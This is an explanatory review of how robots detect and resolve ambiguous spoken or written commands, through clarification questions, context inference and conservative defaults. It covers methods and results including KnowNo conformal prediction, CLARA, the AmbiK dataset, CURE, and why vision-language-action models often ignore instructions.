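# How robots handle ambiguous spoken and written commands: asking, inferring from context, and conservative defaults

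## What an unclear command leaves open and how a robot can respond

People increasingly direct robots in ordinary language, spoken or typed, instead of programming each movement. Ordinary language leaves a lot out. A robot that receives an incomplete command can ask the person what they meant, infer the missing part from context, or choose an action that will do little harm if it has misunderstood. Each response has drawbacks, and researchers in robotics and human-robot interaction have measured some of them.

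Suppose a person says "move the box" to a robot in a room with two boxes, one full of books and one full of glassware. The robot knows every word and can see both boxes, but it doesn't have enough information to tell which one to move or where to put it.

The most obvious gap is the referent, meaning the object, place or person that a word or phrase in a command picks out. "The box" could mean either box. The speaker has not given a destination, which could be a shelf, the next room, or anywhere else outside the doorway. The speaker has also not said how to move the box. The robot can push the books across the floor, but it needs to lift the glassware slowly and keep it upright. Although "box" is singular, a speaker who has forgotten that there are two may want both moved. The speaker has not said when to move the box either, which matters if the robot is halfway through another job.

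The gaps in a command are related, so filling one helps fill the others. If the speaker wants a clear path to the door and only one box blocks it, the robot can tell which box to move and roughly where to put it. The contents of that box then largely determine how to move it.

### Kinds of ambiguity

A command is ambiguous when at least two readings fit the words and the scene but call for different actions. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in a kitchen with several cups but clear in a kitchen with one, as Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *AmbiK*. Their dataset pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen commands with a clear version of each.

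*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity about which object is meant from ambiguity about what to do with it. A speaker may name a class with several members in the room ("the chair"), use an adjective that fits more than one of them ("the large chair"), or use a phrase such as "to the left of", whose meaning depends on where one stands. The action can be unclear even when the object is certain, as in "deal with the cup", which could mean to set it upright, move it or throw it away. Of the 11,601 ambiguous instructions in the dataset, 46% name a class with several members, about 20% leave the action open, 19% use an ambiguous adjective and 15% depend on a viewpoint. A language model wrote many of these instructions from templates aimed at each type, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people talk this way.

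Other gaps fall outside that scheme. *SG-CoT* (2026) describes a planner that looks up objects in a graph of the scene, and it treats a missing destination as a separate type of gap. When told to move a red block "away", the planner finds the block but no target location, so it asks for one. Ivanova and colleagues add manner, such as whether to pour a sauce into the dish slowly or all at once.

Two identical boxes of printer paper give "the box" two possible referents, but either will do, and a robot that stopped to ask would be a nuisance. Ivanova and colleagues therefore count an instruction as ambiguous only if a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences, and Ding and colleagues only if the missing information forces the robot into "hazardous guesswork" or a request for clarification. These definitions are sensible for building a test, but they combine how many readings there are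 with how bad the wrong one would be, and a robot has to estimate these separately.

Vagueness and uncertainty differ from ambiguity because neither is a choice between distinct readings, and they call for different remedies. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that robotics researchers use the three terms interchangeably, which makes results hard to compare. There is only one table in "Clean this table thoroughly", but the command is vague because thorough cleaning has no exact threshold. If the robot cannot see under the table, "Pick up the toy car from under the table" leaves it uncertain, and the remedy is to go and look.

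### Commands that are impossible, dangerous or merely short

An infeasible command is one that the robot cannot carry out, even if it understands the words. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same command can be clear, ambiguous or infeasible depending on the robot. Its example is "he looks tired, can you help him?", spoken in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. The request is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee. It is infeasible for a cleaning robot, which can do nothing useful, and ambiguous for a massage robot, which could help but needs to know more.

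A robot can also ask a question when a command is infeasible under every reading, but it asks for an alternative instead of asking which reading the user meant. When a user tells the planner in *SG-CoT* to put a block in a purple bowl and there is no purple bowl, the planner says so and asks for another destination.

A command can also be clear and within the robot's ability but dangerous, such as "Put the box of books on the stove" when a burner is lit. Asking "which box?" would not address the danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark separately measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, whether it can predict that a task is possible, and whether it requests human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

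Other commands are merely brief, like most of what people say to each other while working. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained why brevity usually causes no trouble. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes talk as a cooperative activity in which speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, a principle Grice called the maxim of quantity. He compared this to helping with a car repair, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six".

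Grice had doubts about the rule against giving more information than needed, because the surplus might only waste time. But he also noted that it can mislead listeners, who look for a point in it. A short command is therefore some evidence of what the speaker means. A speaker who says only "the box" presumably thinks those words are enough, so the listener can infer which box they would be enough to identify.

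The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan add that speakers do not have to get the wording right alone. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), they use "grounding" for the process by which two people come to believe together that the listener has understood, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The two people try to keep their joint effort low, and saying something incomplete and letting the listener help often takes less effort than composing a flawless sentence. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had already found this pattern in how people refer to things, in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986). The speaker prefers to start with a simple noun phrase, and the two people repair, expand or replace it only if necessary.

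On this account, a speaker who says "move the box" is making a first attempt and relies on the listener to object if the words are not enough. Human listeners can do this with little effort, by pointing and saying "you mean this one?" or by offering another description of the same thing. People also check understanding more strictly when the task demands it. In one exchange that Clark and Brennan reproduce, an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump names a part and waits for an "okay" before saying where it goes.

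Most brief commands are not ambiguous to a person. People know to wash the vegetables before making a salad, and Ivanova and colleagues, building on Grice, hold that a robot should not ask whether to do so, because a user who wants them unwashed has to mention it. Human helpers do sometimes ask for clarification, however, so a robot that behaved like one would ask occasionally. Clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which one person follows another's instructions, according to figures that Ivanova and colleagues take from Madureira and Schlangen.

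Unlike a human listener, a robot may lack the shared past that the speaker takes for granted. *OntoPlan* (2026), which tests a household planner, includes requests for "the new juice we bought yesterday" and for the vase that Anna gave the speaker, neither of which a robot can identify by camera alone. The planner asked whether the new juice was the one in the kitchen or the one in the bathroom, and whether a particular vase was Anna's. When the user answered, the robot succeeded with both requests. When a fixed automatic reply replaced the user's answer, it brought the right juice but failed with the vase. The user's reply about the vase also specified which bedroom was "my bedroom", which the planner had not asked.

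### Asking, inferring and holding back

The robot facing the two boxes can ask a clarification question, which is a question that helps it choose between readings of a command, such as "the books or the glassware?" Asking takes time and attention. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments on interruptions. Bailey and colleagues found that interrupting people in the middle of a task increased completion time, errors, discomfort and anxiety compared with interrupting them at natural breaks. In a study by Mannem and colleagues, people gave lower usability ratings to robots that interrupted their human teammates.

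People react differently to being asked questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people answered a system's questions about their household objects, either while tidying or afterwards. One found the questions "a bit disruptive", and another had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. A third enjoyed chatting while working. Even people who like being consulted will tire of over-asking, which is asking when the command was clear.

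Context-based disambiguation means choosing a reading from the scene, memory, gestures or common sense, without asking. If the speaker is pointing at the books, or the books are blocking the door, the robot can act on that cue. The characteristic harm is overstepping, which means acting confidently on a wrong reading. Ding and colleagues give an invented example in which a surgeon says "pass me the vial from the tray" and the tray holds both a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. A robot that guesses gives no sign that the command was unclear, so in the case of the boxes, people may not notice a mistake until they hear glass break.

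Ding and colleagues sort earlier work into guessing and asking, which leaves out a third option, the conservative default. This is an action a robot takes when unsure because it will do little harm if the robot has misunderstood. The simplest example is staying still. This usually leaves the task undone, which is sometimes harmful, for instance if the robot was told to move a box that is in front of a fire exit.

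A robot can respond differently to each unclear part of a command. It might infer from the blocked door that the speaker wants the path cleared, ask which box to take because both are partly in the way, and handle the chosen box as if it held glass. Gentle handling takes a few extra seconds, but it means the robot doesn't have to ask or guess how carefully to move the box.

### From words to movement

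The points at which a robot could ask for clarification or hold back depend on how its software turns a sentence into motion. Current systems do this in two main ways, which are often combined.

A language-model planner is a large language model that turns a command and a description of the scene into steps for the robot. SayCan and Inner Monologue were early examples. According to *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), SayCan tied the language model's proposed steps to what the robot's ready-made skills could do, and Inner Monologue fed scene descriptions, human feedback and reports of success back to the model as text. In many newer systems the planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images as well as text and answers in text.

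The planner writes steps such as "go to the books, pick up the box, go to the shelf, put it down", and separate controllers turn each step into joint movements. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a simulated home in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*. At each moment, their model either chooses one of 116 predefined skills, such as picking up a named object or driving to the coffee table, or writes a question to the user. Because the simulator supplies the skills ready-made, the experiment tests the model's decisions separately from the errors a real gripper might make.

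A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a command directly into robot movements. Engineers usually start from a VLM and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the result as a policy

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

where, at time $t$, $I_t$ stands for the camera images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's readings of its own joints. The output $A_t$ is a short run of future actions. Google's RT-2, the first VLA, expressed these actions as text tokens; many later models generate smooth, continuous movement instead.

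With the two boxes, a planner has to state its choice in words before the robot moves, so other software can inspect the choice or apply conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's scores to build a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability. In the basic VLA, the choice becomes visible only when the gripper moves toward a box, and $A_t$ can't represent a question.

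Many systems now layer the two designs. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts "flat" VLAs, in which one model maps instructions to movement, with hierarchical ones, in which a VLM planner directs VLA modules. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 is hierarchical. Parada describes a VLM that talks to people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, and a VLA that moves the body. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a more capable VLA, which Parada introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The distinction between the designs is also becoming less clear because some single-network VLAs write out a subtask in text before they produce actions, as Kadam and Parsa note. Researchers also use the term "VLA" differently. Ramrakhya and colleagues apply it to their model, although it outputs the names of skills, which is a planner's job.

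### Homes and factories

At home, almost anyone may speak to the robot, including guests and small children. Sun and colleagues note that children and older people may give ungrammatical instructions, which adds ambiguity. People at home also refer to objects by remembering who bought them or where they used to stand. Many objects within reach are fragile, and some are irreplaceable. Kitchens have no safety fencing, so a toddler or a dog can be underfoot at any moment.

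In a factory, the production sequence can determine which part a robot should pick up and where it should go before anyone gives a command. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line required and placed them in sorting containers. One Google model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. In *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported a 96% success rate and noted that the company had not disclosed the number of attempts or how long the task took. A bracket is cheap to replace, but a wrong one that travels down the line can be expensive. The people nearby are mostly workers who know the machine, and machine safety standards govern how it must behave around them. Asking a question is also more disruptive on a production line, where everything downstream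 may have to wait for the answer, than at home, where it interrupts one person.

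## Recognising that a command is unclear

Before a robot can ask, infer or hold back, its software has to detect that the command has more than one reading. The easiest signal to obtain is the language model's confidence. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ideally, a planner told to "move the box" in a room with two boxes would divide its probability evenly between them, and the robot could treat the even split as a reason to ask.

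### Why raw confidence is a poor signal

One problem is length. The probability that a model gives to a whole step $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_k$:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

Almost every extra token lowers a sentence's total probability, so "lift the box of glassware and carry it upright to the shelf" tends to score lower than "push the books", whatever the speaker wanted. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues measured the effect in simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks". A robot that relied on whole-sentence probabilities asked for help every time, while one that used their method asked 79% of the time with the same target success rate. Correcting the sentence scores for length made no real difference.

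Models also tend to be overconfident. Ivanova and colleagues report that GPT models in particular often score their first choice far above the rest, and they link this to earlier findings about models fine-tuned on human feedback. Irrelevant biases also distort the scores. When Ren and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 lists of options labelled A to E, it favoured D and E over A and B.

Ding and colleagues make the more basic objection that confidence is a property of the model, while ambiguity is a property of the command and the scene. A planner can be highly confident about an ambiguous command, choosing the box of books because people move books more often than glassware, and have low confidence about a clear command because it names an unfamiliar tool.

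### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren and colleagues still used the model's confidence, but obtained it by turning planning into a multiple-choice test. Their method, KnowNo, then applies conformal prediction to the scores.

First, an object detector lists what is in view as text. A language model reads this list, the command and a few worked examples, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five, and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probabilities of the letters A to E serve as scores. Because every answer is now a single token, the length of an option no longer affects its score.

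These scores can still be badly off, so the researchers calibrate them on $N = 400$ scenarios for which they know the right option. Write $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ for the score that the model gives to the right option $y_i$ in scenario $i$. The "nonconformity score" is

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

which is large when the model gave the right answer little credit. The user picks a tolerable error rate $\epsilon$, and the method computes

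$$\hat q = \text{the } \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil}{N} \text{ empirical quantile of } \kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_N$$

The method sorts the 400 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil 401(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. For an error rate $\epsilon$ of 15%, that is the 341st score.

In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose score is at least $1 - \hat q$. These options form the prediction set:

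$$C(x_{\text{test}}) = \{\, y : \hat f(x_{\text{test}})_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the right option with at least the chosen probability:

$$P\big(y_{\text{test}} \in C(x_{\text{test}})\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its nonconformity score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st lowest is therefore at least 341/401, just over 85%. This holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives right answers low confidence scores, which lowers the threshold, lets more options through and makes the robot ask more questions.

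There is some fine print. The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected, and a real robot has only one, which could be unlucky. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version. If $Z$ is the calibration set and $\hat\epsilon$ the error rate used in calibrating, then with probability $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $Z$,

$$P\big(y_{\text{test}} \in C(x_{\text{test}}) \mid Z\big) \ge \text{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat\epsilon \rfloor$$

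where the right-hand side is the $\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution. They set $\delta$ to 0.01. To be 99% sure of an 85% success rate with 400 scenarios, one has to calibrate as though the target error rate were about 11%.

In the main example, a robot sees a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on a counter and hears "place the bowl in the microwave". The model gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 to putting the metal bowl in the microwave, 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin, and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin. Calibration gave $\hat q = 0.79$, so the threshold is $1 - \hat q = 0.21$. Both microwave options pass, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person chooses plastic.

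A robot that took the top-scoring option would also have got this right, by a margin of 0.03. The scores reflect how plausible each step looks as a reading of the command, and a step that could start a fire scored almost as high as a harmless one.

### Jobs with several steps

What a robot sees at its third step depends on what it did at the second. The steps of a job are therefore not independent draws from one source, and the argument above fails. Errors also accumulate. If a plan has ten independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 60% of the time.

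Ren and colleagues treat a whole sequence of $T$ steps as one data point and give it the score of its weakest step:

$$\hat f(\bar x)_{\bar y} = \min_{t \in [T]} \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}$$

They then calibrate as before. If the lowest-scoring right answer in a sequence passes the threshold, the other right answers do too, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without seeing the rest of the job in advance. The guarantee now covers the entire job. However, the threshold has to be lower to admit the right answer that the model scored lowest anywhere in the sequence, so the robot asks more questions.

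### What the 2023 experiments found

The main KnowNo experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. Their success rates are now out of date, but researchers still compare new methods with KnowNo.

In a simulator, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to commands with an odd name for an object ("receptacle"), a vague number or a vague location ("next to"). The target was 85% success. In 200 trials per setting, the KnowNo method came closest to it overall. Prompting the model to list all the options that might be right worked much less well, and the arm completed only 35% of the tasks with vague locations.

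Two further tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched items, put them away or threw them out. The main comparison method, Simple Set, treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a chosen level. The researchers tuned that level so that both methods would produce the same number of correct plans and could be compared on how many questions they asked.

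| Test and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking clearly helped, and calibration cut the question rate by 14 percentage points in both tests. But KnowNo still asked a lot. In the sorting test, 92% of trials included at least one question. In the kitchen test, some of the questions were probably unnecessary, since KnowNo asked 67% of the time, while Ivanova and colleagues count 170 of the dataset's 300 tasks (57%) as ambiguous. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the question rate rose to 86%, as the theory predicts for a weaker model.

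The opposite error also occurred. One kitchen command was "put the soda in the drawer", when there were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers to choose from. KnowNo's set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot would not have asked. The user happened to want this, so the case counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attributed the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. Conformal prediction limits how often the robot is wrong, and a robot can stay within that limit by guessing correctly on ambiguous commands.

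### What the guarantee does not cover

The guaranteed success rate holds only if the calibration scenarios resemble the ones the robot will meet. A robot calibrated on kitchen counters with three objects has no such guarantee in a cluttered garage, or in the same kitchen when a guest phrases things differently. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over commands, so an 85% success rate can combine near-perfect results on clear commands with frequent mistakes on ambiguous ones.

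The proof assumes that people answer correctly. The 15% does not include errors caused by someone mishearing the question, or saying "the plastic one" while thinking of a different bowl. When several options are acceptable at a step, the robot presents them in order of score, and the proof also assumes that the person chooses the highest-scoring acceptable one.

Another weakness is that the model may not list the right step. The correct answer is then "an option not listed here", and the person has to supply the step. This works only if the catch-all option scores high enough to enter the prediction set. Otherwise the robot may carry out a wrong step without asking, and the miss counts towards its permitted error rate. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a VLM that checks descriptions of a robot's candidate movements, and it similarly includes a "none" option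 for when no candidate is suitable.

KnowNo's most serious omission is that it does not estimate how much harm each mistake would do, so it cannot treat dangerous mistakes differently from minor ones. Putting a Coke in the wrong drawer and putting a metal bowl in the microwave each count as one error, so a robot could meet its 85% target even if all its mistakes were on dangerous commands. Lowering $\epsilon$ reduces both kinds of mistake, but it also makes the robot ask more questions about drawers.

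The guarantee also covers only the choice of a step given a text description of the scene, not perception or execution. In the sorting test, the object detector often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers did not put them in the same scene. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks were completed, because the gripper sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

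### CLARA: asking the model the same thing 15 times

KnowNo needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. It also does not distinguish between a command with two readings and one the robot cannot carry out. CLARA, the 2023 system that treats the same request differently for cooking, cleaning and massage robots, addresses both problems.

Park and colleagues reasoned that if a command is clear, small changes to the prompt should not change the plan. CLARA puts the command to the language model 15 times. Each time it selects a different handful of worked examples, shuffles the list of objects and tells the model to consider that the goal may be ambiguous. For "pick a block", in a scene with red, yellow and blue blocks, three runs might yield three different blocks. The system then converts each choice into a vector, a list of numbers that lies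 close to those of words with similar meanings, and averages the distances between pairs:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2}{H(H-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big\lVert g(y_i^k) - g(y_j^k) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $H$ is the number of runs, $K$ is the number of blanks the model fills in (one in this case, the object to pick), $y_i^k$ is the model's answer for blank $k$ in run $i$, and $g$ converts words to vectors. In the block example, the three distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so $\sigma$ is just over 2.1.

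A command counts as uncertain if $\sigma$ exceeds a threshold, which Park and colleagues set at the 80th percentile of the scores for commands known to be clear. About one in five clear commands will therefore exceed it. For each uncertain command, CLARA prompts the model with a description of what the robot can do and a question about whether the robot could do the task. A "yes" marks the command as ambiguous, and any other answer marks it as infeasible. For an ambiguous command, the model writes a reason and a question for the user, and the process starts again with the user's reply added to the prompt.

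The researchers tested CLARA on more than 5,200 commands, most of them written by a language model and checked by people. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unclear command gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one; guessing scores 0.5. With the model InstructGPT, CLARA reached 0.870, barely above the 0.867 of a standard measure based on token probabilities, but its 15 runs made detection possible without those probabilities. The sorting step brought a larger gain, with CLARA putting 71% of commands in the right one of the three categories, against 53% when the model simply chose a category. In 18 set-ups with a real robot handing over objects, it sorted 89% correctly.

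The robot trials also show that over-asking can improve success on ambiguous commands. CLARA asked more questions about both clear and ambiguous commands with GPT-3.5 than with InstructGPT. After the user answered, success on ambiguous commands rose by 33 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and 28 with InstructGPT.

A model can give consistent answers even when a command is ambiguous. "Cook something delicious for me" leaves the dish open, but the model kept choosing bacon and bread, so every score stayed below the threshold of 1.24 and the system treated the command as clear. CLARA can also treat a command as unclear when the robot only lacks information about its surroundings. If the robot needs an object that is out of sight, the system asks the user for clarification, although the robot could go and look. The 15 runs per command also take time and computing power.

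### AmbiK: the same task with and without the ambiguity

KnowNo and CLARA both did well on data that their own developers had assembled. AmbiK, the set of paired kitchen commands by Ivanova and colleagues, was a harder and more independent test. The two versions of each task differ as little as possible. For example, one command is to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other is to pour it into "a mug" in a kitchen that also has a glass one. The pairing makes it possible to detect a method that asks half the time regardless of the command, which could otherwise appear to perform reasonably well.

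The dataset classifies ambiguous tasks by the knowledge needed to resolve them. In 42% the answer depends on the user's preferences, as with the mug, and the robot should ask. In 42.5% common sense is enough, for instance to work out that a toaster is used to toast bread. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues expect the robot to work these out too, but are more forgiving of an obvious question when safety is involved. The scenes contain about 23 objects on average, compared with three or four in KnowNo's kitchen tasks.

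They tried five methods with four language models. The methods included KnowNo and LofreeCP, a conformal method that relies on how often a model repeats an answer instead of token probabilities. The table gives, for some combinations, the share of tasks on which each asked a question.

| Method and model | Clear tasks | Preference tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal robot | 0% | 100% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
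| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% |

None of these combinations asked noticeably more often when the user's preference was unknown. Some never asked, some always asked, and others asked about half the time. The best combination, LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B, produced a larger prediction set for the ambiguous version in only 44% of pairs. A method called Binary, which has the model propose one action and label it "certain" or "uncertain", produced the intended action most often, but it also never asked when used with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

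This is strong evidence against relying on these scores to detect ambiguity, but weaker evidence against conformal prediction itself. The target was 80% coverage, yet KnowNo's sets with GPT-4 contained only 9% of the keywords that identify the intended action in clear tasks, and 2% in preference tasks. Proper calibration should compensate for a weak model with larger sets, so either keyword matching was too strict a measure or the procedure differed from the original. The test also treats an empty set as a decision not to ask, whereas in the original method the robot acts only if exactly one option remains. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on its own kitchen tasks with a version of GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 79% of tasks and asked questions on at least 80%, close to the published result. They suspect that KnowNo's earlier success owed much to short, uniform tasks. All the models date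 from 2024 or earlier, so AmbiK's results do not show how well current ones would perform.

### Training a model to leave fewer options open

Calibration happens after a model's training is over, and the only way it can deal with a poor model is to ask more. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, bring the prediction set into the training itself. They fine-tune the planner with the loss

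$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{CP}}, \qquad L_{\text{CP}} = \text{mean of } \psi \cdot \max(0,\; p_{\max} - \delta)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is averaged over a batch of training examples and penalizes prediction sets that are too large. Here $\delta$ is the conformal threshold, $p_y$ is the probability of the right action $y$ given the prompt $\ell$, and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely other action. The factor $\psi$ is close to one when the right action is in the set and close to zero otherwise, so the penalty applies mainly when the set contains both the right action and a wrong one. Because the threshold shifts as the model learns, the training procedure recalculates it at regular intervals.

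Wang and colleagues tested this with Gemma3-1B, a small model, in a simulated grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors. At a target of 95%, the robot asked for help at 12.7% of steps after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.7% with the new loss. It planned 50% of missions without any help, up from 41%. At a target of 85%, requests for help fell from 3.7% of steps to 1.0%. In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different layout, requests fell from 11.7% to 6%, and coverage stayed above 95% even though the formal guarantee no longer applied.

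The commands in this test, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", were clear. The training removed questions that came from the model's poor planning, not from doubt about what the user meant, so nothing useful was lost. The same training could do harm with ambiguous commands. If each example lists only one reading as correct, the penalty pushes the model to suppress the other reading, which the robot should ask about.

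A robot can also avoid asking some questions by doing more computation. *CovNav* (2026), which studies robots searching for an object, uses conformal prediction to decide when a quick answer from the language model is enough and when the model should reason for longer.

### Separating the sources of uncertainty

A low score can mean that the command is ambiguous, that the task is unfamiliar to the model, or that the plan is likely to fail even if the robot has understood the command. Only ambiguity calls for a clarifying question. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimate the three separately with a method called CURE.

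To judge clarity and the chance of success, a small neural network reads the internal activations of a language model that has processed the command, the scene and the plan. A slower alternative is to ask a language model outright whether the command contains enough information. For familiarity, the researchers train one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is good on inputs like those in training and poor on new ones, so its error indicates how unusual the task is. CURE combines the results as

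$$U = 1 - \alpha_1 (1 - \alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\, p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}$$

where $A_{\text{amb}}$ runs from 0 for a clear command to 1 for an ambiguous one, $p$ is the expected success rate and $A_{\text{sim}}$ is the imitation error. With the published settings, $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.6$, a familiar task with a 90% chance of success has an uncertainty of about 0.10 if the command is clear and 0.64 if it is ambiguous.

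Yin and colleagues measured how well each method's confidence ranked tasks by whether they succeeded, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, the best version of CURE scored 0.466 and KnowNo scored 0.336. On the tabletop tasks, the scores were 0.635 and 0.302. The comparison is a little unfair to KnowNo because it uses the probability of KnowNo's top option instead of the prediction set that triggers a question. In the kitchen, just asking a language model whether the command was ambiguous scored 0.433, which accounts for most of the improvement over KnowNo. The familiarity estimate added little, raising the correlation from 0.417 to 0.454 in the version of CURE without that separate query.

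*CLUE* (2026) also looks inside the model. It trains a network to recognize ambiguity from a VLM's attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the command is linked to each part of the image. The idea is that if there are two apples, "the apple" should link to both, even when the VLM's answer is confident.

A robot could use CURE's separate estimates to decide whether to question the user or check its own plan, but the formula loses that distinction by merging them into one number. The method also needs new training for each set of tasks. $U$ is not calibrated, so a value of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure, and a developer who wants a particular success rate has to add a calibration step.

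## Why models that turn words directly into movement often act without asking

The detection methods above score options that a model has put into words, but a basic VLA returns only a short run of movements.

Many current VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, generate those movements by "flow matching". A part of the network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a trajectory. In training, the software mixes a recorded movement $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$,

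$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and the network learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the recording, given the images and the command. Neither model has a separate component that checks whether the words match anything in view, as Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* The action expert produces a trajectory whatever the command is, even if it is empty.

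Running the expert several times from different noise and checking whether the trajectories disagree is not a reliable way to detect an ambiguous command. Trajectories can differ when the command is clear, because there are many good ways to grasp a single cup. They can also agree when the command is ambiguous. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes a case in which a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. Every sampled movement puts it in the right-hand hole, although the user may be left-handed.

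### How training lets a model skip the words

People who record robot demonstrations usually repeat one task in one scene. A picture of a cabinet then nearly always comes with the command "open the cabinet", and a model that looks at the picture has little reason to read the command. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \cdot \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

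Here $a$ is the action, $v$ the image and $\ell$ the instruction. The term $p(a \mid v)$ is the probability of an action given the scene alone. If the image already determines the instruction, $p(\ell \mid a, v)$ and $p(\ell \mid v)$ are equal and cancel, which leaves $p(a \mid v)$, a policy that doesn't depend on the words. In terms of information,

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the actions depend on the instruction once the scene is known. It cannot exceed the right side, which is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If each scene has only one task, that uncertainty is zero.

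To test this, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with a normal one on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of manipulation tasks.

| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene appears with only one task. In the Goal suite, the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer could appear with "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", and the model without instructions failed nine times in ten. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the normal model. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows commands when the test can be done nearly as well without them.

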